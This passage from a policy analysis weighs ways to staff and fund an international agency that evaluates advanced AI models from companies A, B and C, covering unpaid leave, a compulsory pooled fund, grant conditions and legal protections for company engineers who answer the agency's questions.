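It would be better for engineers to take unpaid leave from A and work under a contract with the agency than to be seconded. This is the closest match to the Tech Force's arrangement for managers. The engineer would be an international official with the usual duties, and A could not stop their salary halfway through an awkward test. But the agency would have to fund the salary, and few engineers might accept what it pays. LawAI doubts that any financial incentive could attract many people from the leading companies, because those companies pay so much more than the government. Letting engineers keep their shares, as the United States does, would attract more of them but would also leave them with a financial interest in A's success.

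With a pooled fund, companies would supply money instead of people, each paying according to a fixed formula. The agency would decide whom to hire, and could choose engineers who had left the industry for good. If 30 evaluators cost €200,000 each a year, the total would be €6 million a year, or €2 million each for A, B and C. That is a small sum for these companies, since Belfield expected their largest training runs to cost billions of dollars.

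The fund should not depend on goodwill, though. If A stopped paying after a bad result, the agency would lose the money for ten evaluators. Governments could prevent this by making the payments compulsory for any company that wanted to sell advanced models in their countries.

The money should also come without conditions. In Britain, a $1 million grant from Meta pays for engineers from other organizations to spend a year building AI tools for government departments, according to TechInformed. This avoids putting Meta's own employees in the departments, but the grant is for open-source tools, which others can freely use and adapt. That suits Meta, which has released AI models for anyone to download. A pooled fund with several donors, none of which had a say over projects, would give each company less influence.

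A fund cannot buy knowledge that exists only inside one company, so the agency would still need A's engineers to answer questions about A's models. They could explain how to run a model or why it behaved strangely in a test, without seeing B's or C's secrets. They could start almost immediately, and the agency would pay them nothing. But A would choose who answered and what they could reveal, so the agency would need a legal right to documents and private interviews, and the engineers would need protection from being fired for answering truthfully. Korbak says he was doing this kind of work when he talked to METR.
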